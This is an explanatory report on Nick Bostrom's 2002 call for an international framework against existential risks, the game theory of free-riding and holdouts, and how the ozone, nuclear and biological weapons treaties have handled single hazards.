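# Nick Bostrom's 2002 call for an international framework against existential risks, and what states built instead

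## What Bostrom recommended in 2002

An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or what it could still become. All-out nuclear war is a familiar example, and newer ones include engineered pandemics and badly designed artificial intelligence (AI). In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended that the world create an institutional framework for reducing such risks jointly and sharing the cost. States have since created many institutions that each address a single danger, including several for AI, but no general framework of the kind he described.

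Most of Bostrom's long paper *Existential Risks* (2002) catalogues ways in which human history could end or go permanently wrong. The paper turns to policy only in its last part, where the recommendation takes up six sentences, about 160 words. Bostrom presented an early version in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper the following year.

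Bostrom's list of dangers reflects the concerns of 2002. He ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction by rough likelihood, as a starting point for discussion, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He had in mind self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, which someone could release to consume the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, followed by the shutdown of a computer simulation we might unknowingly be living in. Fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans whose makers had given it the wrong goal. A genetically engineered virus was fifth, and asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom. He acknowledged that his overall estimate was subjective, but thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He added that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve serious attention.

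### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom sorted risks into six categories by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the outcome affects the members of that group. People can recover from or cope with an endurable outcome, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. Probability is a third dimension.

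| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's formal definition of existential risk covers any risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of this definition, a civilisation that collapses and can never rebuild has suffered an existential disaster even though people go on living. So has a world under a stable and repressive global government, which Bostrom lists among the hazards. Anyone who designs a powerful international authority against existential risk therefore has to consider that it could become such a government. Bostrom does not raise this difficulty where he recommends a framework.

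Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes many terrible events. A conventional world war, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, a severe global recession and moderate global warming are all global but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover from them. He excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan for the same reason, while insisting that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. The distinction matters for policy because recovery lets people learn, which is how societies worked out how to handle epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. An existential disaster allows no second attempt, so he concluded that we cannot rely on institutions that grew out of trial and error, and that prevention takes foresight and a willingness to make sacrifices in advance.

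The definition also relies on subjective probability, which makes agreement among states harder. For Bostrom, a risk exists whenever the best current knowledge leaves some chance of disaster, even if the disaster later proves to have been impossible. For example, some people feared that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody was sure of that yet, so he counts the explosion as the first man-made existential risk. Under a framework based on this definition, countries would be asked to pay for protection against events that have never occurred and perhaps never could, using estimates that their own experts might dispute.

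### The recommendation, sentence by sentence

Section 9.2 of the paper, "Create a framework for international action", starts from the economic premise that lowering existential risk is a global public good. Bostrom cites Kaul, Grunberg and Stern's *Global Public Goods*, a 1999 collection of essays from the United Nations Development Programme, when he first uses the term. In a newspaper article also titled *Global Public Goods*, Kaul (2000) explained the idea by contrasting a piece of cake with a street sign. Once somebody has eaten the cake nobody else can, and its owner can keep others away from it. A street sign does not wear out however many people look at it, and stopping some of them from looking would be costly and pointless. A public good is global when its benefits reach across borders, generations and population groups. Kaul's example is the eradication of smallpox, which protects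 rich and poor alike, as well as people not yet born.

Such goods end up in short supply because those who contribute nothing still benefit, so each party is tempted to wait for others to contribute. Within a country, the state often organises the effort. Kaul pointed out that no institution does this internationally, although states do cooperate when a global good also serves their national interest.

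Bostrom moved from this premise to an ideal, an institutional framework under which all people would share the cost and the responsibility fairly. He wrote "people", not "states", and gave no rule for what is fair. Charging countries by income, by population or by how much danger they create would divide the cost very differently. He also counted as stakeholders all future generations, who would receive most of the benefit but could not help pay for it.

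Bostrom put adequate protection ahead of fairness. If the world cannot share the costs fairly, he argued, it should still attempt "some system" that supplies risk reduction in roughly optimal amounts. In welfare economics, the optimal amount of a public good is the amount at which a little more would cost as much as it is worth to everyone combined. That amount is hard to determine for existential risk reduction because it depends on how heavily one discounts benefits to later generations. Bostrom noted this dependence but did not choose a discount rate.

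Kaul was less willing to give up fairness, arguing that when a scheme neglects equity, people and states lose the will to cooperate and less of the good is supplied. If she is right, an unfair system may also fall short on quantity, which would weaken Bostrom's fallback. I suspect this varies with the hazard. NASA was already running a programme to track near-Earth asteroids when he wrote, and such a survey protects everybody, whoever pays for it, but a ban on a weapon needs the consent of the countries that might feel cheated.

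The second paragraph of section 9.2 makes a separate argument that would hold even if funding were unlimited. Bostrom wrote that many existential risks cannot be reduced by much through measures internal to one country, or even to most countries. He asked whether anyone would really be safer if a majority of countries outlawed some destructive form of nanotechnology and enforced their laws, while a few less scrupulous ones forged ahead. A country that builds a self-replicating machine can cancel the benefit of all the others' restraint, whereas one that contributes nothing to an asteroid survey only leaves it with slightly less funding.

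How much a single outsider matters depends on the technology. Bostrom thought that imperfect enforcement might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that a single breach involving machines that replicate in the wild could end humanity. He also expected nanotechnology to be hard to police because it needs neither the rare isotopes nor the large, recognisable plants that nuclear weapons require.

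Bostrom ended the recommendation by warning that strategic bargaining might make it infeasible to "bribe all the irresponsible parties" into a treaty, even if everybody would be better off if all countries joined. He cited a textbook on welfare economics and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, but did not explain the mechanism. A state whose signature the others badly need can hold out for a larger payment, and several states can do so at once.

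Bostrom ended his call for an international framework with a reason why the world might not get one. He remained doubtful in the next section of the paper, where he wrote that broad consensus among states is slow, difficult and in many instances impossible, and recommended a readiness to use preemptive force as a last resort. His remaining advice was to do more research, raise public awareness, influence the order in which technologies arrive, fund programmes against specific hazards, and give the avoidance of existential disaster priority in moral decisions.

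Two other passages in the paper broaden the recommendation. In a list of what makes existential risks special, Bostrom wrote that respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major one. This goes well beyond sharing costs, since it implies acting against a country's will. In section 9.5, he advised gradually shifting the aim of security policy from unilateral national strength to "an integrated international security system" that can prevent arms races and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He thought nanotechnology might make a coordinated global strategy even more necessary than nuclear weapons had.

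Bostrom's 2002 recommendation was not a plan for restraining AI. It gave AI no special place, and the example in section 9.2 is nanotechnology. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence among the gravest dangers, but he also favoured getting superintelligence early, arguing that it could help against other threats and that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

### What he left open

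Bostrom did not name an organisation or say which states should belong to it, what its budget should be, how members would vote or who would inspect the laboratories. He said that choosing particular security policies was beyond the scope of the paper. He suggested a public watchdog with authority to commission advance reviews of physics experiments that carried a remote chance of catastrophe, and for epidemics he listed monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and quarantine drills, but he offered no such detail for the arms race between nanotechnology powers.

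The wording does not make clear what would count as carrying out the recommendation. An "institutional framework" could mean one body responsible for existential risks in general. But "some system" that yields roughly enough protection might also be a collection of treaties and agencies, one per hazard, provided that together they cover all the risks. The text does not settle the question, but I lean towards the first, stricter reading because Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in his catalogue of causes of extinction, and a treaty on a named hazard cannot cover a danger that nobody has named yet.

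### Earlier calls for international control

More than half a century earlier, governments had debated a scheme that included nearly all the detail Bostrom omitted. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The authority would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security and have the power to license and inspect the rest. It would also do its own research so that it knew enough to recognise misuse. Baruch listed the violations that should be penalised and insisted that no great power could veto punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working.

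The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the Soviet counterproposal required states to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, kept the veto, and left penalties to each country's law. In the final vote in December 1946, ten members backed the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks, and the first Soviet test followed in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, including deep mistrust and clashing interests around the world. By mid-1946, in their account, Washington was negotiating only for propaganda, and Moscow valued the talks for propaganda and for what it could learn about the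 American programme.

According to the same study, such a radical plan got a hearing because a catastrophic war had just ended and the public had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Bostrom had no comparable event to point to for most of his hazards. He did take a warning from the nuclear arms race, which happened even though people had predicted it. Foreseeing a danger does not guarantee that a security system will be ready in time to meet it.

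Even the wish to address more than one technology dates from those years. The commission's mandate covered all major weapons of mass destruction, and Baruch quoted a November 1945 declaration by the American, British and Canadian leaders warning that future weapons might threaten civilisation as gravely as the atomic bomb. But they were concerned with weapons and war, and no one would have been responsible for dealing with an asteroid or a laboratory accident.

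Surveys of extinction from every cause came later. In *The end is nigh*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) discussed nuclear and biological war, ozone loss, runaway warming, comets, particle accelerators, nanotechnology and computers that replace their makers. He first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, then raised it to 40 per cent after considering the "doomsday argument", which infers from our position in the sequence of all human births that humanity may not last long. The article announced his book *The End of the World*, which the Times Higher Education review *Apocalypse sooner or later* describes as a scholarly catalogue of ways humanity could end. Bostrom called the book excellent. In the article, at least, Leslie did not propose an international body.

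Bostrom also mentions the controversy around a 2000 article in *Wired* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy asked for more than Bostrom did: he wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He also thought harder about inspection, accepting that this would require verification on an unprecedented scale, in companies as well as government laboratories.

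The economists also proposed institutions. In *Global Public Goods*, a review of the 1999 collection, Simonis (2000) reports that its editors blamed many international crises on an undersupply of global public goods, which they attributed partly to a mismatch between global goods and policy-making by nation-states. They suggested creating a Global Trusteeship Council within the United Nations to warn of new collective problems, and drawing lessons on financing from the existing Multilateral Ozone Fund. Simonis admired the analysis but doubted that the proposals would overcome vested interests and slow institutions. The publisher's summary of Kaul and colleagues lists the ozone hole, climate change, HIV, drug trafficking and financial volatility as examples, but not human extinction.

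Bostrom combined these two lines of thought by applying the economists' case for collective provision to extinction and permanent ruin, which he treated as one category regardless of cause. His definition included disasters that people survive. The list of hazards and the idea of international control were older, and he said less about how to design an institution than Baruch had in 1946.

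## Why states might fail to cooperate even when all would gain

Bostrom's 2002 recommendation rests on an argument about how states behave, which he compressed into a few sentences. Written out step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. A lower chance of existential disaster benefits every country, including those that did not pay for it.
2. Each government counts only its own share of that benefit, so it spends less than the world as a whole would want.
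3. An institution that shared the cost could correct this.
4. For some risks money is not enough, because one country acting alone can create the danger.
5. Protection against those risks needs the consent of every country capable of creating the danger.
6. A country that knows others need its consent can demand a high price, so talks may fail even when a deal would leave everybody better off.

The argument assumes that governments mostly follow their national interest. Steps 1 to 3 describe free-riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. Steps 4 to 6 describe holdouts, states that stay outside an agreement whose success depends on them.

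### Free-riding

Suppose protection against some danger would cost 40 billion dollars and be worth 10 billion to each of ten states. The total benefit would be 100 billion, but no state will buy the protection alone, since it would spend 40 billion to gain 10 billion. If each pays 4 billion, each comes out 6 billion ahead. But a state does better still if the other nine cover the whole bill, because it then keeps the full 10 billion benefit. The nine would still profit after paying about 4.4 billion each, so a threat to cancel the programme would not be very convincing. If all ten governments reason this way, none of them pays and the protection is not bought.

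Free-riding may not be the only reason governments spend too little on reducing such risks. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* uses standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should already be doing more. If so, part of the shortfall may come from governments failing to serve their own citizens, which sharing the cost with other countries would not fix.

### How many states will join a treaty

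In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) worked out how many states would join a treaty to provide a public good if nobody could force them to. In the simplest version of his model, contributing costs a state *c* and gives every state, itself included, a benefit *b*. No state gains by contributing alone, because *b* is less than *c*, but every state gains if all contribute, because *b* times the number of states is more than *c*.

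The states first decide whether to sign. The members then choose together whatever is best for them as a group, and finally each outsider chooses for itself. Outsiders never contribute, since a contribution costs them more than it brings them. A group of *k* members will contribute only if *k* times *b* exceeds *c*; if the two are equal, contributing would only break even. The treaty therefore becomes worthwhile when membership reaches the first whole number above *c/b*. Barrett proved that membership also stops growing at that size.

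With ten states, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, the stable coalition has four members. Each member receives 4 and gives up 3.5, for a gain of 0.5, while the six outsiders gain 4 each. If a member leaves, the remaining three would give up 3.5 to receive 3, so they stop contributing and the state that left loses its 0.5. If an outsider joins, it receives 5 but gives up 3.5, so its gain drops from 4 to 1.5. A coalition of five is unstable because any member can leave knowing that the other four will keep contributing. Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Such a treaty holds without a world authority, but here it has only four members, and each state would have gained 6.5 if all ten had contributed.

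Raising the cost in this example makes the coalition larger, but also makes cooperation less valuable:

| Cost to each member | Members of the stable coalition | Total gain if all ten contribute | Total gain from the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 65 | 26 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten countries join only when there is little to gain. Barrett concluded that the same holds for the world as a whole, where about 200 countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty only when the total gains from cooperating are small. Nearly every country belongs to the treaty protecting the ozone layer, despite the large gains at stake. Barrett argued that a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was so worthwhile that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had followed. The hard part was to attract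 poorer countries and keep production from moving to non-members, which the treaty threatened with trade sanctions.

States that deal with each other year after year can threaten to punish cheats. The harshest threat, to stop cooperating forever after a single breach, would hold any number of states together if everyone believed it, but Barrett objected that governments can always meet again and agree to forgive. He considered a milder punishment, in which the cheat contributes alone for as long as it had cheated while the others contribute nothing. With ten states and the same numbers as before, each punisher would receive 1 during the punishment but 6.5 if everyone went back to cooperating, so the threat is not credible. With four states, each punisher would receive 1 by punishing and only 0.5 by forgiving, so the threat is credible and the limit is again four members.

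International law does not oblige states to sign treaties, so cooperation could fail even if states always honoured the ones they signed. A treaty that can deter states from staying out can also deter members from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like a state that never joined.

This model has limits. Barrett treats all states as identical and assumes that benefits rise linearly. If they rise differently, large coalitions can form even when much is at stake. He also assumes that no state gains by acting alone. But a rich country threatened with extinction might well gain, just as it would gain by buying the 40-billion programme alone if the protection were worth 50 billion to it.

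Catastrophes may also have a threshold, which changes the incentives. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six students received 40 euros each. Over ten rounds, each student could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common pot, without talking to the others. If the pot reached 120 euros, they kept whatever they had left; otherwise, each faced a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

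Barrett argued that players who could negotiate a treaty would have succeeded easily. If all six sign and pay 20 euros, each keeps 20. If one walks out, the other five do best to cut their joint payment to 84 euros. The deserter can then pay the missing 36 and keep 4, or refuse and have a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 4 on average. Both options are worse than keeping 20 euros by signing, so no player would walk out. When everyone knows the threshold for catastrophe and the catastrophe would be bad enough, the risk of causing it is enough to keep players in the agreement.

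This result holds when states are unsure how bad the catastrophe will be, but it usually fails when they are unsure where the threshold lies. If nobody knows how much effort is enough, each state's contribution only slightly lowers the odds of catastrophe, so each is again tempted to leave the effort to others. Most of the hazards in Bostrom's catalogue have unknown thresholds. For example, nobody knows how much careless work on engineered viruses it would take to cause a catastrophe.

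### When one holdout matters

In Barrett's four-member coalition, the outsiders are freeloaders, but the members still get something for their money. A holdout can do more damage than that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states each run a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a global disaster, and that regulation cuts a state's chance to 0.1 per cent. If the chances are independent, the total yearly risk is:

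| Situation | Chance of disaster per year |
|---|---|
| No state regulates | 9.6% |
| All ten regulate | 1.0% |
| Nine regulate and one holds out | 1.9% |
| Nine regulate, and dangerous work moves to the holdout, raising its own chance to 10% | 10.8% |

A single holdout that carries on as before nearly doubles the risk that remains, but the treaty still removes most of the original danger. If laboratories and their staff move to the unregulated country, the world can end up worse off than with no treaty at all. With these numbers, that happens once the holdout's own risk passes about 8.7 per cent. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of success, because the outcome also depends on what the missing state can do and whether the treaty drives business there.

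Bostrom contrasted ozone-destroying chemicals with machines that replicate in the wild. Damage to the ozone layer adds up across countries, so if nine of ten equal producers stop and production does not move elsewhere, nine tenths of the problem is gone and some smuggling is tolerable. With a self-replicator, the harm depends on the least careful country. Many hazards fall in between, and a hazard can change as the technology becomes cheaper and more states master it.

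Holdouts can also block a deal by demanding too much for their signatures. For example, a ban might be worth 10 to each of ten states, cost each of them 4 in lost business, and work only if all ten sign. Each state would gain 6. But if two states refuse to sign unless they receive 30 each, the other eight would have to pay 60 to gain a total of 48, so the talks collapse and all ten lose. The two might have settled for less, but each had reason to hope that the other would give way first. If the holdouts were paid, other states would also see that they could profit by refusing to sign.

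### How Bostrom developed the argument

The case for preemptive force that Bostrom described in 2002 concerned a nation that resisted all pressure to join a scheme regulating dangerous nanotechnology. He wanted the intervention to be no larger than necessary and suggested compensating the country's people, many of whom would bear no blame.

Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the free-rider problem is worse because future generations cannot pay for their own protection. Even a world state would capture only a small part of the benefit and might spend too little. This weakens step 3 of the argument above, since an institution can share costs perfectly among living people and still neglect later generations.

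In the same paper, Bostrom sorted risks by how much cooperation they require. Any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids by itself. Managing the climate may need an overwhelming majority of industrialised and industrialising countries. Preventing arms races or giving up a dangerous line of research may need every state, because "a single defector could annul any benefits of collaboration". For some future dangers, each state might even have to monitor every significant group or individual on its territory. These differences complicate the idea of a single framework for all existential risks.

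*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Bostrom published in 2019, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and people and governments have widely varying motives. Bostrom considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

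Bostrom used "devastation" to mean the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade, which is less severe than an existential disaster. He described several ways it could happen: individuals might gain the power to destroy cities, states might acquire a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, or millions of people might each do a little harm for private gain, as with a much worse version of global warming. He included artificial intelligence among the technologies that might create the second danger, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

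Bostrom proposed extremely effective preventive policing to stop destructive individuals. His example was a device that everyone would wear around the neck and that would stream sound and video to monitoring stations. To stop destructive states, he proposed global governance that could enforce cooperation even where vital security interests were involved. Some dangers would require both. He wrote that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave out the necessary controls, including a state that objected on privacy grounds.

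Bostrom also thought it unsafe to wait until the danger became obvious. Negotiators need time to explain a scheme, settle its details and set it up. Holdouts and domestic opponents can delay an agreement for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready, another may have changed its mind. He pointed to the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible but still achieved only limited disarmament.

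The 2019 paper also departs from the 2002 ideal of fair sharing. Bostrom wrote that, as far as his hypothesis was concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would in theory suffice. He did not endorse this. He presented his analysis as one reason for stronger global governance, to be weighed against others, and suggested starting with partial measures such as better oversight of biotechnology.

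In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the problem is growing, writing that nobody had produced data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worried that policies built around extreme and unlikely scenarios tend to be bad. This is a reasonable objection to worldwide surveillance, but it is weaker against the holdout argument, which applies to ordinary arms races between states.

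### When the authority is itself the danger

The most serious objection to strong global governance is that it could produce the kind of world government that Bostrom listed as an existential risk. In one version he described, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, so progress stops permanently. In the other, an intolerant world government allows only a small part of the good an advanced civilisation could achieve. He thought a small group might create such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

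The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) developed the worry in *The totalitarian threat*, published in a collection that Bostrom co-edited. In an extract on the website Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he acknowledged that this involved guesswork. The estimate takes into account that a world government may never form. If the chance of one forming were 25 per cent, for example, the estimate would imply a one-in-five chance that such a government, once formed, would become a lasting tyranny.

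In an extract from the draft posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if its next leaders remain believers. As long as freer countries exist, the regime must either expose its future leaders to them, which demoralises those leaders, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would have no freer rivals. He concluded that movement towards world government is the great political danger, and that people who seek it as protection against catastrophe could bring about a worse one.

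Defenders of global governance can reply, as the sociologist James Hughes (2008) did in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, that government is risky but so is anarchy. They can also argue that a coordinating order need not be a dictatorship. In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. He noted that a singleton could contain many different independent groups and could, for example, be a democratic world government.

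A world government founded as a democracy might not remain one. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin objects that people harmed by a world government could not move elsewhere, that voters would know even less about its policies than they know about national ones, and that it could degenerate into authoritarianism. Bostrom conceded much of this in 2019, warning that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. As a safeguard, he suggested surveillance systems that work only with the permission of several independent parties, but he left open how likely anyone was to achieve this in practice.

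Such safeguards require many parties to agree before an authority can act. This makes the authority harder for a tyrant to misuse, but it also lets any one party block action against a real threat. Baruch and the Soviet Union quarrelled over the veto in 1946 for much the same reason. A plural order therefore brings back the holdout problem, and the trade-off is hardest for hazards where a single breach could cause an existential catastrophe.

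The objection is much weaker for milder hazards. Caplan's mechanism requires independent, freer countries to disappear, and a jointly funded asteroid survey or an inspectorate for a few specialised laboratories would not cause that. Bostrom also argued in 2019 only for the capacity to solve very high-stakes problems, not for a body that governs everything else. The reply therefore answers the objection for most of what he recommended in 2002. It does not yet do so for a system that must watch every person and overrule every state, because nobody has shown how to make such a system both effective and safe from capture.

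### Five questions for any institution

These arguments suggest five questions to ask of any body or treaty that might count as part of the framework Bostrom wanted:

1. Which risks does it cover, and could it take on a new one?
2. Do the states that matter for those risks belong to it?
3. What is binding, and who checks?
4. Who pays?
5. What happens to holdouts?

The questions about membership, payment and holdouts come directly from section 9.2 of Bostrom's 2002 paper. The question about coverage is an inference from his decision to treat all existential risks, including unforeseen ones, as one category.

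This report adds the question about binding duties and checks. Section 9.2 does not mention verification, although Bostrom wanted thorough monitoring in his nanotechnology example. The question belongs on the list because a state will hesitate to give up a dangerous technology if it cannot tell whether its rivals have done the same.

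## Treaties and networks for single hazards: ozone, weapons, disease and asteroids

Governments had been making binding agreements against particular dangers for decades before Bostrom's 2002 paper. These agreements differ in what they require, who verifies compliance and what consequences countries face for staying out. Many of these differences result from the hazards themselves. The treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals has gone furthest in overcoming free-riding and holdouts.

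### Ozone: removing the gain from staying out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments began with a framework treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose members promised to cooperate on observation and research and to share information, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. The convention set no limits on CFC production. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, at first requiring industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members later tightened this to an almost complete phase-out.

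Article 4 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying the listed ozone-depleting chemicals from states outside the treaty. Members later also had to stop selling those chemicals to non-members and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member could keep trading if it obeyed the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it.

In the earlier example of ten states, joining cost an outsider 3.5 and brought it a benefit of 1, so it was 2.5 better off outside. If members now close their markets to outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.5 for each closed market, then with four members it loses only 2 in trade and is still better off outside. With six members it loses 3 in trade to save 2.5, so the remaining four do best to join. Once all ten belong, no state gains by leaving, because it would lose 4.5 in trade. The example ignores what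 members lose by giving up trade with outsiders, but it shows that the threat of closed markets works only if the group starts out large. The protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

Trade limits threatened China and India less because both had large home markets, and both planned to give many more households refrigerators. Neither would join without financial help. In London in 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They budgeted 160 million dollars for its first three years and promised up to 80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got about ten more years to meet most of the treaty's limits on the chemicals.

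This is close to the kind of payment that Bostrom feared strategic bargaining would prevent. It worked partly because the fund pays only the agreed extra cost of each project, which leaves a country less room to hold out for more money. The sums were also modest. For 2024 to 2026, donors agreed on 965 million dollars, the largest budget in the fund's history. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the spending.

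Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. In 2018, however, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, researchers traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action. Scientists could detect the violation from outside the country because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample.

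Other conditions also favored the treaty, and few hazards share them. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. Industrial countries also had their own reasons to want a ban, as Barrett argued, so nobody had to persuade a leading power to give up something it considered vital.

In 2016, members meeting in Kigali extended the treaty to cut hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that do almost no harm to ozone but warm the climate. An institution built for one hazard can therefore take on a related one when the same industries and officials are involved.

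### Nuclear safeguards: counting the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed eleven years earlier. It owns no reactors and cannot punish anyone. In arms control, it mainly checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made these checks compulsory for every member that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and those members promise never to acquire one. The five states that had already tested (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate on disarmament.

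Inspections, which the agency calls safeguards, resemble an audit:

1. A state declares all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it.
2. Inspectors compare the plants' records with the declaration, then weigh, count and measure the material themselves.
3. Seals and cameras keep watch between visits.
4. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send these to laboratories, where traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal work that the state did not declare.
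5. The agency draws a conclusion about each state every year. Its board can report a state that has broken its obligations to the United Nations Security Council.

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If the material could go into a weapon with little further processing, inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount within about a month. Such checks are possible because a bomb requires materials that are rare, measurable and hard to produce in secret. Bostrom thought nanotechnology would not require such materials.

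Inspectors who audit only declared material can miss an undeclared plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme while its declared sites passed inspection. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, sometimes at a few hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but a state can refuse it.

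The system also depends on states continuing to admit inspectors. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The treaty has nonetheless held the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. It is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to inspections, because American and Soviet security guarantees also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb.

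Nuclear war, the existential hazard here, lies mostly outside the agency's work. Safeguards in the five recognised nuclear powers are voluntary and cover only the civilian material those states offer. Treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the largest arsenals, but the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens*, an account of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) 2026 yearbook, reports that the two have no successor agreement. It adds that the NPT's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

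### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. The convention's administrative office, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), counts 189 member states, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190. Members must never develop, produce or keep such weapons, or help others to get them. They must also destroy any they have and prevent anyone on their territory from making them. Article I defines the banned items by purpose, so it also covers pathogens that nobody had thought of in 1975.

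The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia made the first such complaint, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. The UN secretary-general can separately investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but this does not help much when a country has a weapons programme and has not yet used the weapons.

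Soviet violations showed early on how little the treaty could do by itself to enforce the ban. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, but after signing, it secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

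Since 1987, members have exchanged annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and past weapons work. According to the support unit, the most reports sent in a single year was 113, so about two in five members sent none even that year. Nobody has the job of visiting the laboratories to check the reports.

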